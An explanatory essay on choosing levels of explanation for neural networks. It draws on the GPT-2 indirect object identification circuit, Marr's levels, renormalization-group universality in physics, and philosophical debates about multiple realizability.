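# Universality, asymptotic explanation and the right level for explaining neural networks

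## What does it mean to explain a neural network at one level rather than another?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why trained neural networks produce the outputs they do. These explanations can be more or less detailed. One researcher might trace a single answer through particular components of one network, while another ignores the network's internals and appeals to how it learned. Both accounts can be true, but they differ in their *explanandum*, the philosophical term for the fact an explanation is meant to explain. Physics has long faced a version of this problem. Very different materials can behave alike on a large scale, which seems to make their small-scale details irrelevant to explaining the similarity.

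### The parts of a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and passes on a number computed from the sum. Training sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them slightly, over many examples, to improve the network's score on some objective. For a language model the main objective is next-token prediction, which means assigning high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next in a text.

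A network's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its *activations*, the numbers its units output, vary with the input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token's position has a running list of activations, called the residual stream, which every component reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream at any layer as the token's initial encoding plus the sum of everything that components have added since. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can sensibly ask what one component contributed.

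Some of those components work on one position at a time, while *attention heads* carry information between positions. A head computes a query vector q at the current position and a key vector k at that position and each earlier one. It gives each position a weight proportional to exp(q·k/√d), where d is the number of entries in each vector, and then brings in information from those positions in proportion to their weights. If a head's query at the end of a sentence matches the keys of names, the head brings information from the names to the end of the sentence.

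A *feature* is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations (a weighted combination of units). Single units make poor features because many of them respond to unrelated things. For example, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A *circuit* is a set of internal components, with the connections between them, that together carry out a computation.

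### One completion, four explanations

A reader expects the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" to continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, also predicts "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained this completion by its components. They worked backwards from the output with a method they named path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence, but along one chosen route they replaced what a head sends with what it sends on a matched sentence containing three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" shrinks, that route matters. The search turned up 26 heads in seven classes, of which three classes do most of the work:

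- *Duplicate token heads* act at the second "John". They attend back to the first one and add a signal that this name has already occurred.
- *S-inhibition heads* act at the end of the sentence. They pick up that signal and steer the name movers' attention away from both Johns.
- *Name mover heads* also act at the end. They attend to the names in the sentence and copy what they attend to, which by now is mostly "Mary".

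Wang and colleagues tested the copying separately by simulating a name mover that attended perfectly to a name. That name was among the model's top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found heads whose roles would be hard to guess from the model's behaviour. Some make the correct answer less likely. Others do little until an experimenter disables the name movers, and then do the copying in their place. Anyone who wants to break or repair this behaviour in GPT-2 small needs to know about these backup heads.

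The second explanation, which Wang and colleagues also give, is the algorithm: find the names, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. It doesn't refer to attention heads, so a network with quite different internals could follow it, as could a person working by hand. It explains why the answer stays the same when the two names in the first clause swap places or the store becomes a park.

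An even coarser account is that the model tends to keep track of who did what to whom. This covers far more sentences, including ones about letters or theft with no repeated name, but it can disagree with the algorithm. Suppose the text is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary was thirsty. John gave a drink to". Both names now occur twice, so the algorithm has no name left to output, whereas a system that tracked roles would still produce "Mary". A *functional description* (an account of what a network computes or tends to do, without specifying which components do it) can therefore be wrong even if the algorithm is right. Success on the test sentences that Wang and colleagues generated is very weak evidence that the model tracks roles, because removing the duplicated name is enough to complete all of them.

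The fourth explanation is based on training. Writers seldom name the giver a second time as the recipient, so a network that scores well on next-token prediction will tend to put more probability on the other name. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that the training objective is one thing people understand well about these systems, since people chose it, and that it can be used to predict surprising behaviour. In one of their examples, from work by McCoy and colleagues, GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because "30" is more common in text. This can be predicted without examining GPT-4's internals. But the objective is compatible with any circuit that gets the probabilities right, so it doesn't explain how a particular network arrives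 at "Mary".

These explanations answer different questions. The heads explain how this particular network does it, and the algorithm explains what procedure it follows. The tendency, if it is real, explains what else the model will get right, and training explains why models of this kind are good at such sentences. If the model were trained again from a different random start, it might have different heads in different places. The explanation based on heads would then need redoing, but the one based on training would still hold.

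Even "the model answered Mary" includes more than one fact to explain, since the model has to prefer "Mary" both to "John" and to every other word. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the two names' scores. It averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. But the model gave the right name only 49% probability on average, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a recent audit of the same model on the same task, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The circuit of 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified mostly explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John". To disable a head, they replaced its output with its average over sentences with other names, which removes the information about which name the head carries but preserves the information that it carries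 a name. Their experiments therefore leave mostly open why the model answers with a name at all, rather than with something like "the cashier".

### Marr's levels

The best-known scheme for sorting such explanations comes from the vision researcher David Marr, who distinguished three levels. *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982) introduces them with a supermarket cash register. The *computational* level covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. A cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the total doesn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are split into two piles, and returning an item cancels its price. Together these constraints define addition, whatever numerals the machine uses. The level of *representation and algorithm* covers the numerals and the procedure, for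 example Arabic numerals and the schoolroom method of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The *hardware* level covers what physically carries out the procedure. A child and a cash register may follow the same procedure with nothing physical in common, and Marr also mentions a tic-tac-toe machine built from a wooden construction set.

Marr thought that the levels were only loosely connected, and concluded that some phenomena can be explained at only one or two of them. Afterimages, the patches people see after staring at a light bulb, are mainly a matter of physical mechanism. The Necker cube is a line drawing that flips between two apparent orientations. Part of the explanation must be a network of neurons with two stable states, but few people would accept an account that left out the drawing's two equally good three-dimensional readings. In the dialogue that closes *Vision*,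 Marr (1982) calls it pointless to try to understand a fast Fourier transform (a standard signal-processing procedure) through the transistors of the computer running it.

Marr also conceded that the levels are not fully independent. The choice of algorithm depends on the hardware, since brains suit parallel procedures and conventional computers suit serial ones. The hardware can even affect what a system computes. Marr suspected that people judge shape from shading by a "poor man's version" of the correct theory, because neurons may have no easy way to carry out that theory. If so, a purely top-level account of human shape perception would describe the wrong computation, and researchers could discover the mistake only by studying the lower levels.

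In the Mary example, next-token prediction roughly fits the top level, the remove-the-duplicate procedure the middle and the attention heads the bottom. Training is harder to place. Ku and colleagues put the training objective at the computational level of the model, but *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that earlier writers applied the levels to the learning process instead. The "algorithm" is then the one that adjusts the weights, and the procedure for picking out Mary is a product of that process. An explanation of how a model acquired a mechanism is easy to confuse with an explanation of how the mechanism works, because both can be assigned to the same level.

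There is also nothing special about having three levels. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had counted four, with a separate level for the mechanisms between algorithm and hardware. Tomaso Poggio, who developed the scheme with Marr, called the levels "not hard and fast divisions" (Poggio (1981), in *Marr's Approach to Vision*). The borders are even harder to find in neural networks, as Ku and colleagues acknowledge. They place circuits at the implementation level, yet a label like "duplicate token head" already describes a function, and beneath the heads are the chips that do the arithmetic. Circuits can also be described in more or less detail. Olah and colleagues treat features as the parts of a circuit, while Wang and colleagues use whole attention heads and note that their definition is coarser. One can go down from there to individual weights,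 or up through classes of heads to the three-step procedure and then to "tracks who did what". "Circuit level" and "coarse functional level" are names for regions of this scale, with no sharp border between them. Explanations nearer the circuit end cite particular components, while those nearer the functional end would still hold if different components did the same job.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue against the hope, held by many interpretability researchers, of finding the one correct way to divide a network into parts. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for extracting features from activations, yield more or fewer features depending on the experimenter's settings, and people tend to take this as a sign that the true set has yet to be found. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists do without a true set of parts.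 A neuron's firing is a simple event in an account of a brain circuit and a complicated mechanism in an account of ion channels, and neither account is the real one. Which level matters most depends largely on the researcher's aim.

The choice of what to explain about a network does seem to depend on our purposes. But once that is chosen, whether a given detail makes a difference to it is a fact about the network, so the choice of level is not entirely a matter of taste. The backup heads in GPT-2 small, for example, exist whether or not they suit anyone's purposes.

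### Two meanings of "universality"

In physics, *universality* means that systems with different small-scale details show the same large-scale behaviour. Physicists use the renormalization group, a method of repeatedly coarsening a description, to work out which details don't affect that behaviour. Interpretability researchers use the word for something close to the reverse, that similar small parts recur in different networks. This usage goes back to *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, which made three deliberately speculative claims, the last of which was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks".

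Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was two kinds of feature they had seen in several image classifiers: curve detectors, and units that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and coarse detail on the other. To show why universality matters, they asked whether anyone would study cells in general if every species had a completely different set of organelles. If universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features". Without it, they would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

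Barez and colleagues distinguish two forms of universality in the interpretability sense. Networks show *strong* universality when they converge on the same internal representations, and *weak* universality when they converge on the same algorithms or computational patterns, even if they encode them differently. Barez and colleagues judge the weak form better supported. It is also closer to the physicist's meaning, since it allows the lower-level encoding to vary while something at a higher level stays the same. Williams and colleagues borrow a useful distinction from philosophy between the *vehicle* of a representation (the internal direction or unit) and its *content* (what it stands for). Two models might share a content, such as positive sentiment, but represent it along directions that play quite different roles in their internal workings.

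The difference between the two senses matters once there is more than one model to explain. Suppose that ten separately trained models all answer "Mary". If all ten contain duplicate token heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers, then the work on GPT-2 small carries over, and a researcher studying an eleventh model knows what to look for. If each model instead uses a different arrangement of components, the findings about the first model's heads still explain why *that* model answered "Mary". They cannot explain why all ten did, because the other nine have no such heads. Combining ten separate circuit explanations would make the agreement look like a coincidence. An explanation of the agreement has to cite something that the ten models have in common, such as the procedure, the task or the training.

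Recurring circuits would not necessarily show that the more detailed explanation is the right one, either. If all ten models contained the same heads, that similarity would have its own cause, which might well be the training objective. We would then be explaining the recurring circuits at a coarser level.

One answer from one model may need a different kind of explanation from behaviour common to many models, and most of what people want to know about neural networks lies somewhere between the two. Which facts about neural networks can be explained without the detail, and how would anyone know?

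## How do physicists explain why different materials behave alike?

Physicists can explain why different fluids and magnets behave alike. They can calculate which microscopic details do not affect the large-scale behaviour and show why. Much of the philosophical argument about levels of explanation rests on this one case.

### One curve for many fluids

A closed vessel of hot water contains liquid with vapour above it. As the vessel gets hotter, the liquid expands and the vapour becomes denser. At 647 kelvin and about 220 times atmospheric pressure, the difference between them disappears. This is water's *critical point*. Carbon dioxide's is at 304 kelvin, slightly above room temperature, and about a third of the pressure.

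Despite these differences, the gap between the liquid and vapour densities closes in the same way in both fluids. Just below the critical temperature Tc, the gap is proportional to ((Tc − T)/Tc)^β, where the *critical exponent* β is about 0.33 for both. With an exponent of one third, the gap halves whenever the temperature gets eight times closer to Tc.

In 1945, the chemist Edward Guggenheim took eight fluids, including neon, xenon, nitrogen and methane, and divided each one's temperatures and densities by their values at its critical point. When he plotted the results together, they fell on a single curve. *Universality and RG Explanations*, by the philosopher Robert Batterman (2017), presents this plot as striking evidence of universality ("RG" stands for renormalization group). The University of Rhode Island lecture note *Law of corresponding states* gives the gap between liquid and vapor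 densities, in units of the critical density, as about 3.5 × (1 − T/Tc)^(1/3), where Tc is the critical temperature. The formula fits simple molecules like Guggenheim's best. Water has the same exponent but a somewhat wider gap than the formula implies.

A magnet loses its magnetization above a critical temperature, and near that temperature the magnetization follows the same power law as the density gap in a fluid. Physicists call both quantities *order parameters*. In data from 1971 that Batterman tabulates, the exponent β is 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon and 0.359 for superfluid helium. It is 0.315 for the three-dimensional Ising model, a simplified magnet in which each site of a grid has a "spin" that points up or down. In the two-dimensional Ising model β is only 1/8, so the exponent depends on the number of dimensions.

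Three-dimensional systems fall into more than one class, although Batterman puts all his three-dimensional cases in the same one, "within experimental error". More precise work has since shown that ordinary fluids and the Ising model share an exponent of about 0.326, while superfluid helium has about 0.35 and magnets whose spins can point in any direction have about 0.37. The theory successfully accounts for these differences, because the systems' order parameters have different symmetries. But the values are close, so two similar exponents are weak evidence that two materials are alike for the same reason.

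An explanation of why fluids behave alike existed long before the renormalization group. In the nineteenth century Johannes van der Waals proposed an equation for fluids with two constants for each substance, one for the size of its molecules and one for their attraction. When pressure, volume and temperature are measured in units of their values at the critical point, both constants cancel, leaving (p + 3/V²)(3V − 1) = 8T for every fluid. The equation therefore implies that all fluids share a single curve, but it gives that curve the wrong exponent, 1/2. At 1% below the critical temperature, it gives a difference between liquid and gas densities of about 0.4 times the critical density, where Guggenheim's formula gives 0.75.

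The same error affects a family of *mean field* theories, in which each molecule or spin responds to the average of the others. Leo Kadanoff's *Theories of Matter* (2010) recounts how Lev Landau showed that one method of calculation covers them all and gives the same result for every system with a given symmetry. Physicists found this uniformity attractive, but they still needed to explain why the exponent isn't 1/2 and why it changes with the number of dimensions.

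But the average describes the fluid poorly near the critical point. The liquid contains bubbles of vapour, which contain droplets of liquid, and so on down to a few molecules. The *correlation length*, roughly the size of the largest patches, grows without limit as the fluid approaches its critical point, even though each molecule still pulls only on those nearby. Kadanoff, whose early papers Batterman quotes at length, argued that such large fluctuations can depend only on broad features of the forces between molecules, such as their symmetry. The renormalization group gave physicists a way to check this by calculation.

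### Coarse-graining again and again

The procedure is easiest to follow in a two-dimensional Ising model. The model has a *Hamiltonian*, a formula for the energy of any arrangement of spins, under which neighbouring spins that agree have lower energy. Kadanoff's method goes as follows:

1. Divide the grid into blocks, for example 81 spins into nine blocks of nine.
2. Replace each block with one spin, pointing whichever way most of its nine spins point.
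3. Find a new Hamiltonian under which these block spins behave as the blocks did.
4. Shrink the picture by a factor of three, so that the block spins sit as close together as the original spins did.
5. Repeat.

Finding the new Hamiltonian is the hard part. It usually contains couplings the old one lacked, such as couplings between spins that aren't nearest neighbours, and Batterman concedes that choosing it is partly an art. The choice of averaging rule matters much less, which he takes as another sign that the large-scale behaviour is insensitive to detail.

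Each round changes the values of the Hamiltonian's parameters, and the physicist tracks these changes. Suppose a magnet is slightly above its critical temperature, with a correlation length of 81 grid spacings. After one round the correlation length is 27 spacings, and after four it is one spacing, as expected for a magnet far from its critical temperature. The magnet's distance from the critical temperature has grown, which makes it a *relevant* parameter. An external magnetic field is also relevant. Parameters that shrink from round to round are *irrelevant*.

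In a magnet at exactly the critical temperature, with no external field, the correlation length is infinite, and it stays infinite when divided by three. The relevant parameters are zero and the irrelevant ones shrink toward zero, so the Hamiltonian approaches a *fixed point*, a description that another round of coarse-graining leaves unchanged. All systems that approach the same fixed point form a *universality class*.

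Dimension and symmetry don't fade in this way. Grouping the spins of a flat sheet produces another flat sheet, however often it is repeated. If the original Hamiltonian and the averaging rule both treat up and down alike, so does every later Hamiltonian. Universality classes depend on dimension and symmetry because the procedure preserves them while removing many other features.

It removes the range of the forces, among other features. Kadanoff considered a parameter λ, the strength of the coupling between second-nearest neighbours divided by that between nearest neighbours. According to the universality hypothesis, raising λ from 0 to 1 shifts the critical temperature and multiplies the other variables by constants, but leaves the form of the curves unchanged. So λ is irrelevant to the exponent but affects the critical temperature. Knowing water's universality class is therefore not enough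 to calculate its critical temperature, 647 kelvin.

The exponent comes from how fast the parameters change near the fixed point. In the two-dimensional Ising model, which physicists have solved exactly, each round with blocks three spins wide triples the distance from the critical temperature and multiplies the magnetization by about 1.147. A magnet three times as far from the critical temperature must therefore have about 1.147 times the magnetization, so the power law's exponent must be 1/8, because 3^(1/8) is about 1.147. Both growth factors depend on the procedure near the fixed point, not on where a particular magnet started, so every system in the class has the same exponent.

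Only an infinite system can have an infinite correlation length and reach the fixed point. Batterman argues that the calculation still explains the behaviour of real fluids, because a large finite system near its critical point starts close to an infinite critical one and changes in much the same way for many rounds. Other philosophers dispute how much this explanation depends on the infinite limit.

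### The central limit theorem as coarse-graining

The same reasoning works outside physics. Under the central limit theorem in probability theory, the sum of many independent random quantities has a nearly Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, almost regardless of how each quantity is distributed. This explains a kind of universality, in which totals of very different things have distributions of the same shape.

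We can read the theorem as coarse-graining. We start with a long row of independent random numbers drawn from the same distribution, group them into pairs, and replace each pair x₁, x₂ with (x₁ + x₂)/√2. The sum combines the two numbers, and the division rescales the result. Then we pair up the new numbers and repeat. After ten rounds, each number is the sum of 1,024 of the originals, divided by 32.

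The parameters to track are the distribution's *cumulants*, a series of numbers that describe its shape. The first is the mean and the second is the variance, which measures spread. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth measures how heavy its tails are. The cumulants of independent variables add, so summing two variables with the same distribution doubles each cumulant. Dividing the sum by √2 then divides its k-th cumulant by 2^(k/2). One round therefore multiplies the k-th cumulant by 2^(1 − k/2). *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations* (Ashworth, Liò and Caso, 2025) uses this rule to test what small neural networks learn about coarse-graining.

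The table starts from two very different distributions. The first is an exponential distribution of waiting times with a mean of one minute, where short waits are common and long ones rare. The second is a coin toss that gives 0 or 2 with equal probability.

| Cumulant | Multiplied each round by | Waiting time: start | After ten rounds | Coin toss: start | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
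| Mean | 1.41 | 1 | 32 | 1 | 32 |
| Variance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0.71 | 2 | 0.063 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 6 | 0.006 | −2 | −0.002 |

The waiting time starts out strongly lopsided and the coin toss symmetric, and their fourth cumulants have opposite signs. After ten rounds the two distributions are almost the same. Every cumulant from the third upwards is irrelevant, in the same technical sense as the range of the forces in a magnet. Only a Gaussian has all of these equal to zero, and a Gaussian with mean zero is a fixed point of the procedure. The variance stays constant (physicists call such a parameter *marginal*) and determines which Gaussian the distribution approaches.

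The mean is relevant, and it plays the same role as the distance from the critical temperature in a magnet. The usual statement of the theorem first subtracts the mean, much as a physicist has to set the temperature to its critical value. Any error in the subtraction grows with each round. If the mean is 0.001 instead of zero, it will be about 1 after twenty rounds, as large as the standard deviation in the table.

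Which parameters are relevant also depends on how one rescales. *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group* (2010) treats the divisor as a free choice. Any divisor larger than √2 makes a distribution with finite variance collapse towards a single value. With a divisor of 2, each round averages the pair, which preserves the mean and halves the variance. The variance is then irrelevant, and the mean survives. Using the same data, someone who wants to know the average wait over a year can ignore the spread of waiting times, but someone who wants to know how much the total varies from year to year can't.

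*Renormalization-group perspective on spontaneous stochasticity* (2026) notes that the "irrelevant" terms, though they shrink, determine how quickly sums approach the Gaussian and what corrections it needs along the way. These corrections can be large for rare events. After ten rounds, the total of 1,024 waiting times has a third cumulant of only 0.063, yet it is about 1.8 times as likely as a Gaussian to land more than four standard deviations above its mean. A researcher studying typical totals can ignore the fact that the ingredients were waiting times, but it matters for extreme totals.

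The theorem also requires finite variance, without which the procedure may lead to a different fixed point. The variables must be independent, or nearly so, and this condition fails near a critical point, where distant spins are correlated. *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory* (Jona-Lasinio, 2000) describes the critical point as where the ordinary central limit theorem fails and a new limit theorem replaces it.

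He illustrates this with a model in which pairs of spins interact, then pairs of pairs, and so on, with a number c between 1 and 2 that sets how strongly large blocks interact. At high temperatures the sums are still Gaussian in the limit. At the critical temperature they fluctuate too much for √2 to be the right divisor. With the divisor corrected, one round multiplies a small fourth-order departure from the Gaussian by 2/c². If c is 1.5, this factor is 0.89 and the departure fades. If c is 1.3, it is 1.18, so the departure grows and we need a different, non-Gaussian fixed point to describe the system. Whether this detail is relevant therefore depends on c, and we can only find out by doing the calculation.

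### Batterman's two why-questions

One could also explain each fluid's behaviour separately, from its own molecules. *The Devil in the Details* (Batterman, 2002) argues that this would explain why a particular system behaved as it did, which is a different question from why the same pattern appears in different systems.

His later paper illustrates the difference with rainbows. To explain the spacing and brightness of the bows in a particular rainbow, we might need the sizes and shapes of the raindrops in that shower. But the drops differ from shower to shower, while the pattern stays the same. As with the ten models that all answer "Mary", combining the explanations of individual rainbows wouldn't explain why they share the pattern.

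Another of Batterman's examples is the buckling of struts. A slender strut with ends free to pivot buckles under a load of π²EI/L², where L is its length, I depends on the shape of its cross-section and E is the stiffness of its material. An account of the atoms in a steel strut could explain why that strut buckled at a certain load, but not why wooden struts obey the same formula. Explaining that requires an argument that, whatever the material, its microscopic structure affects the load only through E.

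Batterman argues that explaining a universal pattern means showing that the details which distinguish the systems are irrelevant to it. An *asymptotic explanation* does this by taking a limit, such as very large size, and showing which details stop mattering as the limit is approached. For critical phenomena, he thinks it has to explain both why the behaviour is stable when the microscopic details change and why it depends on dimension and symmetry. He argues that the standard philosophical theories of explanation, which focus on tracing causes and mechanisms or on unifying many facts under a few principles, don't account for this. An earlier paper, *Multiple Realizability and Universality* (Batterman, 2000), extends the idea to psychology, where creatures with very different physical make-ups seem to share mental states.

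He cites the physicist Michael Fisher in support. In Fisher's view, even if a computer could solve the fundamental equations for every material, and the exponent turned out to depend only on dimension and symmetry, "one would still have no understanding of why this was the case".

This seems right to me as a claim about what the computer's output would contain, but -- stated baldly -- it undersells brute calculation.

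Someone with such a computer could change one parameter at a time, as Kadanoff imagined doing with λ, and see which changes leave the exponent the same. An unchanged exponent would be good evidence that a detail is irrelevant over the range tested, but it wouldn't explain why or show what happens outside that range. In the central limit example, one could calculate the exact distribution of the sum of 1,024 waiting times, then of 1,024 coin tosses, and find that both are nearly Gaussian. The rule for cumulants explains why, and it also covers dice, rainfall and any other independent quantities with finite cumulants.

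### Minimal models

The Ising model leaves out nearly everything about a real magnet, and even more about a fluid, yet physicists use it to explain the behaviour of both. In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) ask how such a simplified model can explain anything about real systems. They think the obvious answer, that the model shares the features that matter with its target and leaves out the rest, is incomplete.

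Their main example is a lattice gas, a model of a fluid made of identical particles on a grid with hexagonal symmetry. Each particle moves in one of six directions, and no two particles at the same site may move in the same direction. At each time step, every particle moves to the next site in its direction. Particles that meet may then change direction, under rules that conserve the number of particles and their total momentum. For instance, two particles that collide head-on leave in opposite directions along a different line.

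Molecules in real fluids, by contrast, have a continuous range of speeds and positions, and they exert complicated forces on each other. But if one averages the lattice gas over many sites, its slow flows obey the standard equations of fluid motion to a good approximation. In a channel, the gas moves fastest in the middle and slows towards the walls, with the same parabolic profile as water in a pipe.

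The lattice gas and real fluids do have some things in common. Their particles affect only others nearby, collisions conserve particle number and momentum, and on a large scale the flow has no preferred direction. Batterman and Rice hold that listing these features leaves three questions open:

- Why does the flow pattern require these features?
- Why do the other details, which the model omits or gets wrong, make no difference?
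- Why do such different fluids all have these features?

Physicists explain why a lattice gas model behaves like real fluids by showing that they belong to one universality class. They use coarse-graining to identify the details that don't affect the large-scale flow, and the pattern depends on the features that remain. On this view, the lattice gas explains the behaviour of water because both have been shown to belong to the same class, and they resemble each other as a result of belonging to it.

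The history of lattice gases supports demanding a demonstration that a detail doesn't affect large-scale behavior. Earlier versions used a square grid, with four directions of motion instead of six. They had local collisions and conserved particle number and momentum, but their large-scale flow depended on its angle to the grid, so they failed as models of ordinary fluids. Six directions are enough in two dimensions. Researchers needed the mathematics of the averaged equations to see why the number matters, because it seems like a detail that averaging would remove.

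Coarse-graining can't as easily explain why different fluids share these features. It can show that a gas whose collisions didn't conserve momentum would flow differently, but mechanics has to explain why collisions between real molecules conserve it. Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, holds that an explanation based on common features doesn't have to include why they are common.

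Batterman and Rice also apply their account to biology, using Ronald Fisher's explanation of why so many species produce about as many males as females. If males are scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so parents who produce extra sons have more grandchildren, and the advantage lasts until the numbers even out. The argument uses almost no details of how a given species lives, but it assumes that sons and daughters take about the same resources to raise and that mates come from the population at large. Where brothers compete for mates, as in some parasitic wasps, mothers produce far more daughters. Biologists found these limits by working through particular assumptions and species, without a general procedure like the renormalization group for separating relevant details from irrelevant ones.

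## If a function can be realized in many ways, is its explanation independent of the details?

In the 1960s and 1970s the philosophers of mind Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor argued that many different physical systems could have the same kind of mind, and concluded that psychology doesn't reduce to a science of the brain. Their premise was *multiple realizability*, the idea that different lower-level arrangements can have the same higher-level property or function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, pain might be a brain state in a mammal, an electronic state in a suitably programmed computer and a state of green slime in an extraterrestrial. The procedure that picks out "Mary" may also be multiply realizable.

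### A square peg and a bad coin

Putnam's best-known example is a board with two holes, a circle one inch across and a square one inch on each side. A cubical peg measuring 15/16 of an inch goes through the square hole but not the round one. Geometry explains why. Each face of the peg is narrower than the square hole, but its diagonal is about 1.33 inches, which is too wide for the round one. A physicist could in principle derive the same result from the particles in the peg and the board. According to Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, Putnam thought this derivation would be either no explanation or a "terrible" one. Nearly everything in the derivation is irrelevant, and it applies to only one peg, whereas the geometry applies to any rigid peg and board of the same dimensions.

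The complaint that a physical explanation includes irrelevant details is separate from the complaint that it lacks generality. Putnam remarked in a footnote that psychological states would differ from their physical realizations even if only ordinary protoplasm could have them. In that case the psychological description would cover exactly the same creatures as the physical one, so it would be no more general. Only the complaint about irrelevance would remain, and Sober finds it unclear what notion of relevance could support it.

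Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) makes the argument about laws instead of single events. The special sciences, such as economics and psychology, are all those other than basic physics. Fodor says that to reduce an economic law of the form "S₁ brings about S₂" to physics, we need a physical law "P₁ brings about P₂" and two *bridge laws*, which match S₁ with P₁ and S₂ with P₂. His example is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and keep the other.

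Fodor accepted that every payment is a physical event, but payments can involve strings of shell beads, dollar bills or signing a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unrelated items joined by "or", and a bridge law linking economics to physics would have to include every possible currency. Fodor thought it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if such a list matched a natural category of physics. So economics doesn't reduce to physics, even though everything it deals with is physical. He expected the same of psychology, but accepted that evidence could overturn this view.

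### Does extra detail make an explanation worse?

Sober replies that Putnam confused details that don't interest him with details that don't explain. It would be wrong to say that the peg fits the square hole because it is green, since its colour has no effect on whether it fits. The particles do have an effect, because they make up the peg and keep it rigid, so an account of them explains the fit even though it may include more detail than we want. Sober thinks the choice between the breadth of a higher-level explanation and the depth of a lower-level one is a matter of taste.

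He also shows how much a higher-level law can leave out. Suppose every cigarette contains one of two carcinogens. With invented numbers, 60% of smokers inhale the first, which gives them a 20% chance of lung cancer, and 40% inhale the second, which gives them a 10% chance. The overall chance for a smoker is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10% = 16%. This is an average over the cigarettes now on sale, so it would change if manufacturers switched from one carcinogen to the other. Someone who knows which carcinogen a particular smoker inhaled can estimate that smoker's risk more accurately. If the two carcinogens tend to produce different tumours, they may also be able to choose a better treatment.

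If both carcinogens gave a 16% chance, knowing which one a person inhaled would add nothing to knowing that they smoked. The philosopher James Woodward calls this *conditional irrelevance*. Multiple realizability doesn't guarantee conditional irrelevance, and Sober expects that it usually won't hold. Knowing how many ways a property can be realized is therefore very little help in judging whether the differences between them matter.

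Sober points out that the economic law follows logically from a physical law for each currency plus a complete list of currencies. Fodor objects that a list joined by "or" can't be a law. But the law that water boils above 100°C also amounts to a list (it boils at 101°C, at 102°C and so on). Sober concedes that water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, whereas currencies work in different ways. He still sees no reason why the word "or" should stop the derivation from explaining the economic law.

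Sober's argument works best for explaining one smoker's cancer. Ross (2020), in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, objects that Putnam and Fodor wanted to explain types of event, such as lung cancer across a population. She uses an *interventionist* account of causation, under which C causes E if changing C, with the background held fixed, changes E. Removing one carcinogen from cigarettes would prevent some cases of lung cancer, while getting people to stop smoking would prevent most of them. Smoking therefore accounts for more of the difference between people who get the disease and people who don't. An account of lung cancer across a population that cites one carcinogen explains too few of the cases, which is the opposite of the fault Sober considered.

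Too much detail can also mislead. Ross borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a pigeon trained to peck at anything red is shown a scarlet target and pecks at it. Saying that the pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet suggests that it would have ignored a crimson one.

Ross considers whether we could explain a disease by citing all its possible causes together, such as all the carcinogens for cancer. The example is *retinitis pigmentosa*, an eye disease with somewhere between 75 and 300 known genetic causes. Scientists rarely explain such a disease by listing its causes, and it isn't clear what it would mean to intervene on a list of alternatives. The list also doesn't explain why so many mutations have the same result. Biologists explain that by finding a point where the causes converge, which here is the death of the retina's light-sensitive cells. This common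 pathway lies well above the genes but well below the patient's loss of sight. For Ross, then, the right level is wherever the causes converge, which might be a molecule, a cell or a habit, and higher levels aren't always better.

Her smoking example is weaker here than she allows. Cigarettes contain many carcinogens, which explains why smokers are exposed to them, but not why chemically different substances cause the same disease. To explain that, we need something the substances do inside the body, such as damaging DNA.

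Sober and Ross are mostly explaining different things, so both can be right. Clarke distinguishes two claims in *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail*. A rule about the drug mescaline that covers all mammals can explain the hallucinations of both a woman called Eve and a monkey called Mojo, so it trivially explains more cases than a rule about humans. But it is controversial whether it explains *Eve's* hallucinations any better. Ross needs only the trivial claim to prefer smoking as an explanation of cancer in a population, while Putnam needed the controversial one because he was explaining what happened to one peg.

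### Jade and pain

Sober does not dispute Fodor's higher-level laws, only the claim that physics cannot explain them. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, asks whether they would be laws at all.

Kim's analogy is jade, which turned out to be two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose we found that every piece of green jade ever observed had been jadeite. We would then have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite, so we could no longer say that the observations supported "jade is green". A law should be *projectible*, meaning that observed cases support predictions about new ones. Kim thinks generalizations about jade fail this test because "jade" names two kinds of thing.

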